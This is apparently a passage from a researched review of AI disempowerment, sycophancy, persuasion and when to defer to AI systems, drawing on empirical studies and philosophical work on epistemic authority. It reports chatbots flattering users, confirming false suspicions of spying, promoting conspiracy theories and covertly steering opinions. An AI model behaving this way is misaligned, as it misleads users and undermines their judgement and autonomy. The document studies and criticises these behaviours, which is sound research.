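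A transcript rarely shows what a user values or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for answers that could distort a user's beliefs, and for users who handed over moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the chatbot. They compare this potential with the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her health, but disempowers her only by acting against what the patient considers her own interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or a report of having acted on a false belief.

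Severe potential for each kind of disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The table gives the rates as odds. The figure of 1 in 6,000 comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
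| Value judgements | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Actual distortion of actions appears slightly more common than severe potential for it because the researchers also looked for actual distortion in conversations with only moderate potential.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who bring personal problems to a chatbot.

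In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often it confirmed what users already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. Users asked for this confirmation and built further suspicions on it. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. The users who expressed regret had mostly sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and typically made comments such as "it wasn't me".

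### Authority projection

Sharma and colleagues use the term authority projection for treating a chatbot's guidance as superior or definitive. In mild cases, a user says something like "you're the expert on this". In moderate cases, the user regularly puts the chatbot's judgement above their own, and in severe cases, they explicitly submit to it. Most of these users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. A smaller group called it "Master" or something similar, and some of them asked its permission for everyday decisions.

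These users give the chatbot de facto authority. Some of the milder cases may be reasonable, since a chatbot can have far more information than the user about tax rules or drug interactions. The severe cases go well beyond epistemic authority.

The researchers class authority projection, along with emotional attachment, dependency and personal vulnerability, as a factor that amplifies disempowerment rather than a form of it. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. Conversations with more authority projection tended to have more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had actually occurred. This is a correlation, and a person in crisis might both defer more and act more rashly without one causing the other.

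Deference is not always harmful, in their view. Children rightly defer to parents, patients commonly and appropriately treat doctors as authorities, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up control. Deference is harmful when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with her values. Someone who lets a chatbot plan all her meals and is content with the result has deferred a great deal without being disempowered.

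### What the conversation records cannot show

Conversation records have no comparison group, so they cannot measure influence. Suppose Claude tells a user that her boyfriend is manipulative and she leaves him. She might have left anyway, and she may have asked because she had already half decided to. The researchers also could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so their count of actual distortion is probably too low. It leaves out anyone who regretted taking the advice but never came back to say so.

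Errors by the rating model matter more when what is being rated is rare. The model rated 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In tests, the model came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, which is good agreement but leaves room for errors of this size. The filter erred in the other direction, missing slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

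The rates are also per conversation rather than per person. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 520 a year. If severe potential to distort beliefs turned up at random in 1 conversation in 1,300, about a third of such users would meet it at least once a year. If it instead recurred for the same vulnerable people, it would reach far fewer users but affect each of them much more. Sharma and colleagues' data cannot distinguish these possibilities, which call for different responses.

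The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. It also rose within personal topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer users may have complained about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

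Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential above average, but gave ratings well below average when there were signs that they had already acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. Ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Approval is therefore a poor warning signal, which is a problem for developers who train models on it.

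All the data came from one company's product, and users of other chatbots may ask different things and get different answers. Anthropic also decided what its researchers would look for. It has acknowledged that analyses published by AI companies often address questions the companies chose, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design studies of Claude's usage data.

### Sycophancy

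Sycophancy was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs. Flattering a user or agreeing with her too readily can influence her even if she keeps the opinion she started with, because a candid listener might have changed her mind.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on each post had found the writer at fault. This is a rough standard, but the commenters had no reason to please the writer. On average, the 11 AI models tested sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

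In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points (25 per cent) more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends, but they trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

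These figures compare people whose chatbot approved of their conduct with people whose chatbot disapproved. No group talked to a neutral chatbot or thought the conflict over alone. The disapproving version probably made some people think worse of their own conduct, so flattery may account for only part of the 25 per cent. The researchers had also asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict changes how people judge their own behaviour, but not that the flattered participants judged it less accurately than they would have alone. The researchers also recorded only what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

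Cheng and colleagues suggest that the change occurred because the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. This is a form of framing, since a user who hears only about her own reasons has less cause to doubt them. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about imaginary conflicts, and a warm, friendly chatbot style changed their judgement of who was right no more than a machine-like one did. Cheng and colleagues later published an expanded version in *Science* (2026), with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

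People may give a sycophantic chatbot's agreement too much weight because they do not know how easily it agrees. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she was right in a quarrel. She asks a candid friend, who sides with people 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 10 per cent of the time when they are wrong. If the friend sides with her, she should be 90 per cent sure that she was right. If she instead asks a chatbot that sides with people 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 51 per cent of the time when they are wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.51), or about 64 per cent. If she treats the chatbot like the friend, she will still be 90 per cent sure. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the approving chatbot as objective about as often as the disapproving one, which suggests that many would make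 this mistake.

### Influence by argument and influence by standing

A chatbot can change people's minds by argument, giving reasons that would be about as convincing on an unsigned leaflet. It can also change their minds by standing, because they take it to be an expert or a neutral party. Deference and the influence that authority projection makes possible are both influence by standing. The two kinds of influence call for different remedies, because telling people that a system is fallible may weaken its standing but does not make a good argument less convincing.

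Researchers can separate the influence of a message's argument from that of its source by showing everybody the same text and changing only the name of the source. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment of this kind in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI system or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. On these topics, then, the messages' influence came almost entirely from their arguments.

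Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more willing to hear an opposing political view when they thought it came from AI rather than a person. They were also more willing to share it and felt less hostile towards the other side. This may be because people do not suspect a machine of trying to win the argument. If so, a company that had instructed its model to win would benefit from that assumption.

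Advice about money seems to work differently from political argument. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. This is consistent with people deferring to the assistant, but also with people recognising a practical suggestion as sensible without needing the theory behind it.

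### Persuading better than experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system, which removed most of the influence of the partner's status. In the first three studies, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more for persuading better.

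The AI systems were more persuasive than every group, by 8.2 points over the ordinary participants, 5.9 over the canvassers and 4.6 over the debaters. Forty-three debaters came back and practised with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they improved by only 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI systems without these limits wrote 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI systems also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups in the study, those that made more claims persuaded more. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports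 a consistent result from earlier experiments with voters, in which chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts.

Participants do not seem to have checked the claims much. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for the effect of the number of claims. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Readers may also take many claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, persuasion by argument is hard to separate from persuasion by authority, since the reader is judging how knowledgeable her partner seems instead of weighing the reasons.

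Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them and which some laws prohibit. This distinction is a natural defence of AI persuasion, but it protects readers only if they inspect the reasons, and few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

Arguments from chatbots do not reliably lead people towards the truth, either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for it or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a model had promoted the theory. Later corrections reversed the damage. Instructing the models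 to give only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, so deployers' choices matter a great deal.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour in a fourth study. Participants talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence. In the experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, talking to a chatbot made no measurable difference to donations. Hackenburg's team had given its system a fundraising strategy, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

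Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared. The AI systems' remaining effect suggests that people had been saying what they thought, since an effect that came only from a wish to please the researchers would probably not have lasted at all.

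### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that researchers had picked. A chatbot that tried to steer its users in secret would have to wait for them to bring the topic up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes this point using an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it, both of which are necessary for the message to change someone's mind. Experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation guarantee that they receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

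Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

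Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into a political argument.

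The average shift of about 1 point could mean that only 1 user in 20 raised the policy and the hidden arguments moved those users by the full 21 points, or that every user raised it and the arguments had only a twentieth of that effect. In the first case, a company that wanted to steer opinion could increase its influence, for example by having its chatbot bring up politics unprompted, though users would then be more likely to notice.

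Other evidence also suggests that ordinary chatbot use changes political opinions very little. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's natural political leaning had no measurable effect on the people who talked to it, but that explicitly instructing the model to argue for one side did. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in experiments has not shown up in the real world, although every political campaign has access to the technology. Real-world effects would be hard to spot, so their apparent absence is weaker evidence than the eight-week trial.

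### Where hidden steering could still work

The trial is reassuring for anyone who fears that a chatbot could quietly turn its users against a policy they support. But a shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would still be a million people, enough to decide a close vote if one company steered all its users the same way and nobody found out. Rival chatbots that leaned in different directions would cancel out some of the effect.

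The result is weaker evidence about decisions that people bring to an AI system themselves. In the farming experiment, the analysts had to decide how to measure yield to finish the job, so the agent did not have to wait for a chance to discuss it. The people in the Princeton study had likewise come to choose a book, and the AI system changed many of the choices in both experiments. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had a harder task because it argued against opinions that people already held, on a subject that many of them may rarely have mentioned. Hidden steering is therefore more likely to work on a choice of supplier, treatment or method than on a vote.

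Writing tools are another likely source of influence, because they work on every text a person gives them. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research in which language models rewrote social media posts on contested topics. The models changed the slant of the posts even when told to keep the original meaning. Different companies' models tended to shift posts the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty, so rival products would not cancel out the bias. In simulations of social networks, these small changes accumulated and gradually shifted opinion. This has so far appeared only in simulations, and real opinions may not build up so smoothly, because persuasive effects faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

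The same researchers recreated the feature on the social network X that uses its chatbot, Grok, to explain posts. They found that the recreated feature was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions to the chatbot one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Somebody reading one explanation could not have noticed the imbalance, which appears only when many explanations are compared.

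## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI system?

Nobody has time to check everything an AI system tells them, so people need some way to decide when to defer to it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about governments and human experts, and one of their best-known answers supports far more deference than most professionals would like.

### The case for deference

Joseph Raz's service conception of authority holds that authorities justify themselves by serving the people they direct. He argued that a party normally has authority over someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses taxation as an example. Citizens already have reason to give a fair share of resources for the common good, and a government helps them do it by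 setting up an efficient and fair tax system.

An adviser can pass this test and still make many mistakes, because it only has to do better than the subject would alone. Raz also required directives to be based on reasons that already apply to the subject. A shopping assistant that steers readers towards sponsored books fails that requirement, however well it covers the catalogue.

Linda Zagzebski extended the theory from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks people should believe an authority if they conscientiously judge that doing so makes them "more likely to form a belief that survives my conscientious self-reflection" than working the matter out themselves. Their reason does not depend on what the authority believes. A driver whose GPS shows the station on the left has reason to think it is there,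 and she would have had the same reason to think it was on the right if the GPS had shown that. Zagzebski counts GPS systems and even thermometers as authorities in this sense.

The most disputed part of the theory is preemption. In Zagzebski's version, someone who learns that an authority believes something should adopt the belief and let that fact replace all her earlier reasons for and against it. Arnon Keren accepts preemption, but he argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that Raz's test cannot explain why believing an authority is rational, because authority over action and authority over belief differ too much. For example, a government can give drivers a duty to keep to 55 miles an hour by announcing that limit, but a doctor's statement that a knee is damaged does not make it true. The reason to believe an adviser therefore has to be the adviser's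 accuracy.

People do not necessarily have a duty to follow an adviser, even a very accurate one. Stephen Darwall imagined a financial adviser whose clients would do better by following her instructions than by investing on their own. She passes Raz's test, yet she has no standing to demand that they comply, and they are not accountable to her if they refuse. Raz could reply that her instructions are only recommendations for people who want to be richer. Users of an investment chatbot may likewise have an excellent reason to follow it without being obliged to.

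### What overriding costs

Defenders of preemption rely mainly on the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate.

In the earlier example, a system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70 per cent correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the system is right in 27 of those disagreements, or about 79 per cent. If the person always follows the system, she gets 90 questions right. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she loses 13.5 right answers and gains 3.5 on average, which leaves her with 80. That is half the improvement she would get by always following the system.

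People override a system when they feel sure, not at random. Suppose someone feels sure on 20 of 100 questions and overrides the system only on those, and the system is right on 18 of the 20, its usual rate. The result then depends on how often she is right when she feels sure.

| What the person does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 70 |
| Overrides it in a random half of disagreements | 80 |
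| Overrides it when sure, and is right on 16 of those 20 | 88 |
| Always follows it | 90 |
| Overrides it when sure, and is right on 19 of those 20 | 91 |

A person who overrides an AI system when she feels certain gains one right answer if her certainty is an excellent guide to whether she is right, and loses two if it is only a good one. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse by overriding the algorithm.

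This argument holds only if the 90 per cent track record comes from questions like the one at hand and the person knows the figure. Participants in the film experiments may well have reasoned this way, and their past experience of chatbots misled them.

### When to override

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann explain why a layperson should normally set aside her own evidence once an authority has given an opinion. Besides the opinion itself, she gets reason to believe that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so. If she weighs that evidence again herself, she adds a worse reading of it to a better one.

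This reasoning fails when the decision-maker has evidence that the authority never had, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did from hearing the caller. A doctor may likewise learn something from a patient that is missing from the records the AI system processed.

Contrary evidence justifies overriding a system that is right 90 per cent of the time only if the evidence is stronger than 9 to 1, the odds that the system is right. The person's own contrary opinion, which is right 70 per cent of the time, has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Dividing 9 by 2.33 gives odds of 3.86 to 1 in favour of the system, which is the 79 per cent calculated above.

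Suppose an AI system estimates from a patient's records a 10 per cent chance that a medicine caused her rash. The patient then tells her doctor that she had the same rash the last time she took the medicine, which nobody had recorded. If patients report this 20 times as often when the medicine is to blame as when it is not, the probability that it caused the rash rises to about 69 per cent. The doctor should then override the system, even if it is much better than the doctor at diagnosing rashes in general.

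Overriding a system can also be reasonable without new evidence if the system does badly on that type of case. For example, a system could be right 90 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time on the rarest tenth of cases. Someone who is right on 70 per cent of those rare cases should decide them herself and defer to the system on the rest, which raises overall accuracy to 91 per cent. To do this she needs separate error rates for different types of case, not just an overall figure.

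An answer's apparent absurdity is a weak reason to reject it. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so laypeople should reject only some of them, and never merely because they are outrageous. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, also defends a limited form of preemption that leaves room for rational disagreement in a small range of cases. Raz advised looking out for clear cases in which a directive should give way and otherwise not reopening the question, since reopening it every time would lose the benefit of having an authority.

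### Lange's case against preemption

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) thinks that these exceptions do not go far enough for AI. He argues that the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. He accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, and he sees why preemption is tempting, since some systems are more accurate than experts in narrow fields and do not get tired.

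Human experts sometimes overlook a reason that a layperson has noticed. Lange argues that a user is less likely to suspect this of an AI system, because she cannot follow how it reached its answer and its record makes it seem infallible. She may assume that it has already taken her reason into account. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that this objection to deference is strongest for systems whose errors users do not see.

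He also worries that people can become trapped with a bad authority. Members of a closed community can sometimes notice that their leader contradicts himself or stands to gain from what they believe. An AI system may also select what its users read, and it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that could alert them. Developers can correct part of this by having a system express uncertainty, as Kim and colleagues did, but it is harder to correct for a system's influence on the evidence its users would judge it by.

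Lange's remaining objection is that a person who defers to an AI output that comes without reasons has a conclusion but no grounds for it. A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of a human specialist's opinion can usually reconstruct roughly how the specialist was thinking. Lange's argument is about opaque systems and does not really address language models that give reasons with their answers. However, the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments also explained its wrong answers, so a person can read a model's reasons without understanding the case.

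Lange proposes that people should treat an AI authority's output as a weighty reason to be added to their own, a position that philosophers call the total evidence view. He then turns it into a procedure. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
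- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

The conditions are sensible. For example, if two systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time give opposite answers, and their errors are independent, their odds cancel out and the user's own opinion, right 70 per cent of the time, is her best guide. The conditions are also demanding. Lange concedes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, because a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. He thinks that some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

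General-purpose chatbots are far from meeting a standard based on validation, since nobody has validated them on most of the questions people ask. Raz's test is more permissive because it compares deferring with relying on one's own judgment. Someone with a worrying symptom and no doctor to call may do better with an unvalidated chatbot than by guessing, though it would be wrong to treat its answer as settled.

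### Does the total evidence view change what people should do?

A person who follows Lange's procedure accepts the system's answer unless she finds a specific reason not to. A preemptionist who allows exceptions for clear mistakes, unfamiliar cases and evidence the authority lacked would do almost the same. Lange says his user adds the output to her own reasons, but in the ordinary case, when she finds no specific reason to reject the answer, her own reasons do not affect which answer she accepts.

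The views can still lead to different decisions. Suppose that what the patient with the rash tells the doctor is only 6 times as common when the medicine is to blame as when it is not, which is weaker than the system's 9 to 1 against. But the doctor also had her own impression that the medicine was responsible, worth 2.33 to 1. Multiplied together, these come to 14 to 1, which outweighs the system. The doctor will override the system if she weighs everything, but not if she has discarded her impression.

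Who is right depends on where the doctor's impression came from. If she formed it from the same records the system processed, it is mostly a poorer reading of the same evidence and should count for little on either view. If she formed it by examining the patient, the system never had that evidence, and Constantin and Grundmann's argument gives her no reason to drop it. A careful preemptionist and a careful believer in total evidence would therefore reach the same decision. They would still disagree about which instruction works better for people who are not careful. Agarwal's radiologists could combine their own reading with the system's, but they did it so badly that the help was useless on average. Such results suggest that "follow it except in these cases" is a safer instruction for most people than "weigh everything".

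The total evidence view has a clearer advantage on confidence. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger criticises preemption in cases where a person already shares the authority's belief. If she replaces her reasons with the authority's opinion, her own agreement adds no support. In the example with independent errors, she should be about 95 per cent sure of the system's answer when she agrees with it and 79 per cent sure when she disagrees, but strict preemption would leave her 90 per cent sure in both cases.

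This matters for deciding what to check. Take the earlier figures, in which a check costs $8 and an undetected error costs $100, and suppose that a check always finds the error. A strict preemptionist thinks every answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so she checks all 100, at a cost of $800. Someone who keeps track of her own opinion checks only the 34 disagreements, for $272, and loses $300 on the 3 questions that she and the system both got wrong, for a total of $572. She should still follow the system unless a check shows that it is wrong, but she can use her own opinion to choose which answers to check.

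Forming an opinion on every question takes effort too, and the saving disappears if that effort costs her more than $2.28 per question. It also disappears if she and the system tend to make the same mistakes, because her agreement is then no evidence that the answer is safe.

Lange also claims that experts who follow his view will keep their skills because they have to stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic, because an endoscopist whose system works well will seldom meet an exception, and watching for one gives much less practice than finding growths unaided. Experts who want to keep their skills will have to form their own judgements regularly, and a rule about when to defer doesn't require them to.

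### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority at all?

The argument so far has treated an AI system as a source with an error rate, but many philosophers think an epistemic authority has to be more than that. On the usual account, an authority is someone who knows or understands more than others and tells them things. Telling, in this sense, requires an intention to communicate. AI systems probably have neither beliefs nor intentions, so on this account they cannot be authorities, however accurate they are.

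Rico Hauswald replied in 2025 that people's relationship to AI systems is so similar to their relationship to experts that philosophers have to account for the similarity. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald thought philosophers could deny that language models are authorities, grant that the models have beliefs, or change the definition of authority, and he chose the last. On his account, deferring to a system means taking its outputs as signs of the truth that are reliable enough to justify believing what they suggest.

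Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so people have no obligation to rely on a system merely because it predicts well. In their view, however, an authority can emerge when a person properly makes the system part of her own thinking. The person and the system then form a hybrid agent, and others should trust that agent.

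The hybrid of doctor and AI is not always more accurate than the AI alone. In Goh's trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 working by itself. A patient who wanted only the correct diagnosis would have had reason to prefer the model's answer to the doctor's, even if only the doctor understood what it meant. Ferrario and his colleagues' view is more convincing if the patient also wants somebody to explain the diagnosis and adapt the treatment to her life.

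Mizrahi gives two arguments against Hauswald's proposal. The first starts from the idea that language models are "bullshit machines". In philosophy, bullshit means speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that if a model's outputs are bullshit, they do not deserve the respect that people give to an authority. The second argument is that a model cannot take responsibility for its outputs or answer for them.

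Indifference to truth seems the weaker of these objections. People rely on thermometers, which do not care about the temperature. They need to know whether something keeps a system's outputs accurate, and training, testing and access to sources can do that even if the system has no interest in truth. Fisher (2024) reaches a similar position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, arguing that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true, but need not if they have suitable guardrails. In the title of a later reply to Mizrahi, published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

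Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is too strong as a claim about evidence, since a well-tested instrument gives its user a reason to believe a reading even if nobody has accepted responsibility for it. But responsibility does affect how much evidence a person has. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to check before she speaks, and her patient benefits from those checks without seeing them. A patient using a chatbot has to ask who, if anyone, has a comparable reason to find its errors.

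Redefining authority as reliability creates a problem of its own. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that under Hauswald's definition the rings of a tree would be an authority on its age. Bell proposes leaving the definition alone and reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, unless some difference between the two bears on the question. For example, someone choosing between two AI systems in an unfamiliar field can compare them as she would two rival experts, by looking at their track records, whether other authorities agree with them, and whose interests they serve. Agreement is weaker evidence among AI systems than among people, because different companies' models can share a bias, as the Oxford study of rewritten posts found.

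Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend comparing AI systems to experts on the ground that the comparison implies only that AI systems can be a source of epistemic authority, not that they are experts. They argue that a thing may be like an instrument in some ways and like an expert in others. Much of the dispute is then about what counts as an epistemic authority, and in the sense used here, some AI systems do. The critics' arguments show that a user who gets accurate advice from an AI system does not also get somebody who understands her case and will answer for the advice.

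### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into two kinds. In weak automation bias, a person follows a system without consulting easily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, she has looked at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

One of Jovchevski and colleagues' examples of weak automation bias comes from an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed medicines in a simulated system. In simple scenarios, students made the errors that wrong advice recommended 65.8 per cent more often than when they had no advice, partly because they looked up less information. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this failure to check as negligence when the stakes are high, unless people's workload gives them no real chance to check. The earlier formula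 for when a check is worthwhile can express the same standard if the loss includes harm to the patient.

Strong automation bias is more puzzling because, by the track-record argument, one should follow a better source against one's own opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate this bias with a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the system's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times, and the researchers count the 38 as automation bias.

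Counting this way would fault people who are right to defer. The person who always follows a system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 10 mistakes in 100 questions, 7 of which she would have answered correctly by herself. Each of those 7 looks like strong automation bias, yet any other policy open to her might have produced more mistakes. The fair test is whether switching helps more often than it hurts. For the pathologists, it helped 29 times and hurt 38 times, which is not encouraging, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

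Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that such deference may be rational, and answer it with the example of a loan officer. He thinks a small business is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident, and an AI system rates it as high-risk. He follows the system because it is usually accurate, even though he knows its data contain too few people with irregular incomes, like this applicant. Lange's conditions explain why this is a convincing case of bias, since the officer knew that the system was weak on this type of application.

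They also describe a trust game in which participants had to predict whether a stranger would cooperate. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent after advice labelled as coming from AI. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. This is better evidence of misplaced trust than the pathology study, because participants saw only a label and had no record of success on which to base their trust.

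Jovchevski and colleagues also think that strong automation bias undermines a person's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. He concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the system classed it as benign. His action contradicts his own belief. They accept that the argument fails if he trusts the system more than himself, because he has then changed his mind about the nodule and is no longer acting against his belief.

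One fallback position is that trust has to respond to errors over time. Someone who sees a system fail repeatedly and trusts it as much as ever is no longer governing her own beliefs. This seems right, though it takes more than a few failures to reach that point. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of getting three or more of its first ten answers wrong. Three errors in ten are a good reason to start checking, but they do not prove that the system is worse than its record.

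### Decisions that call for one's own judgement

Under Raz's independence condition, an authority has no claim to be followed when acting on one's own understanding matters more than acting correctly. A team of government psychologists might be able to choose better friends for someone than he would, but he should still choose his own. The same may be true of choosing a present for a parent.

Some obligations between people also require a person to fulfil them herself. Battisti calls these authenticity-based obligations and argues that using a language model to fulfil them is generally a problem because it fails to respect the other person. An apology is a plausible example. The Claude users who regretted sending a partner a message Claude had drafted, and said "it wasn't me", seem to have felt this way, although the message may have been better written than anything they would have sent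 themselves.

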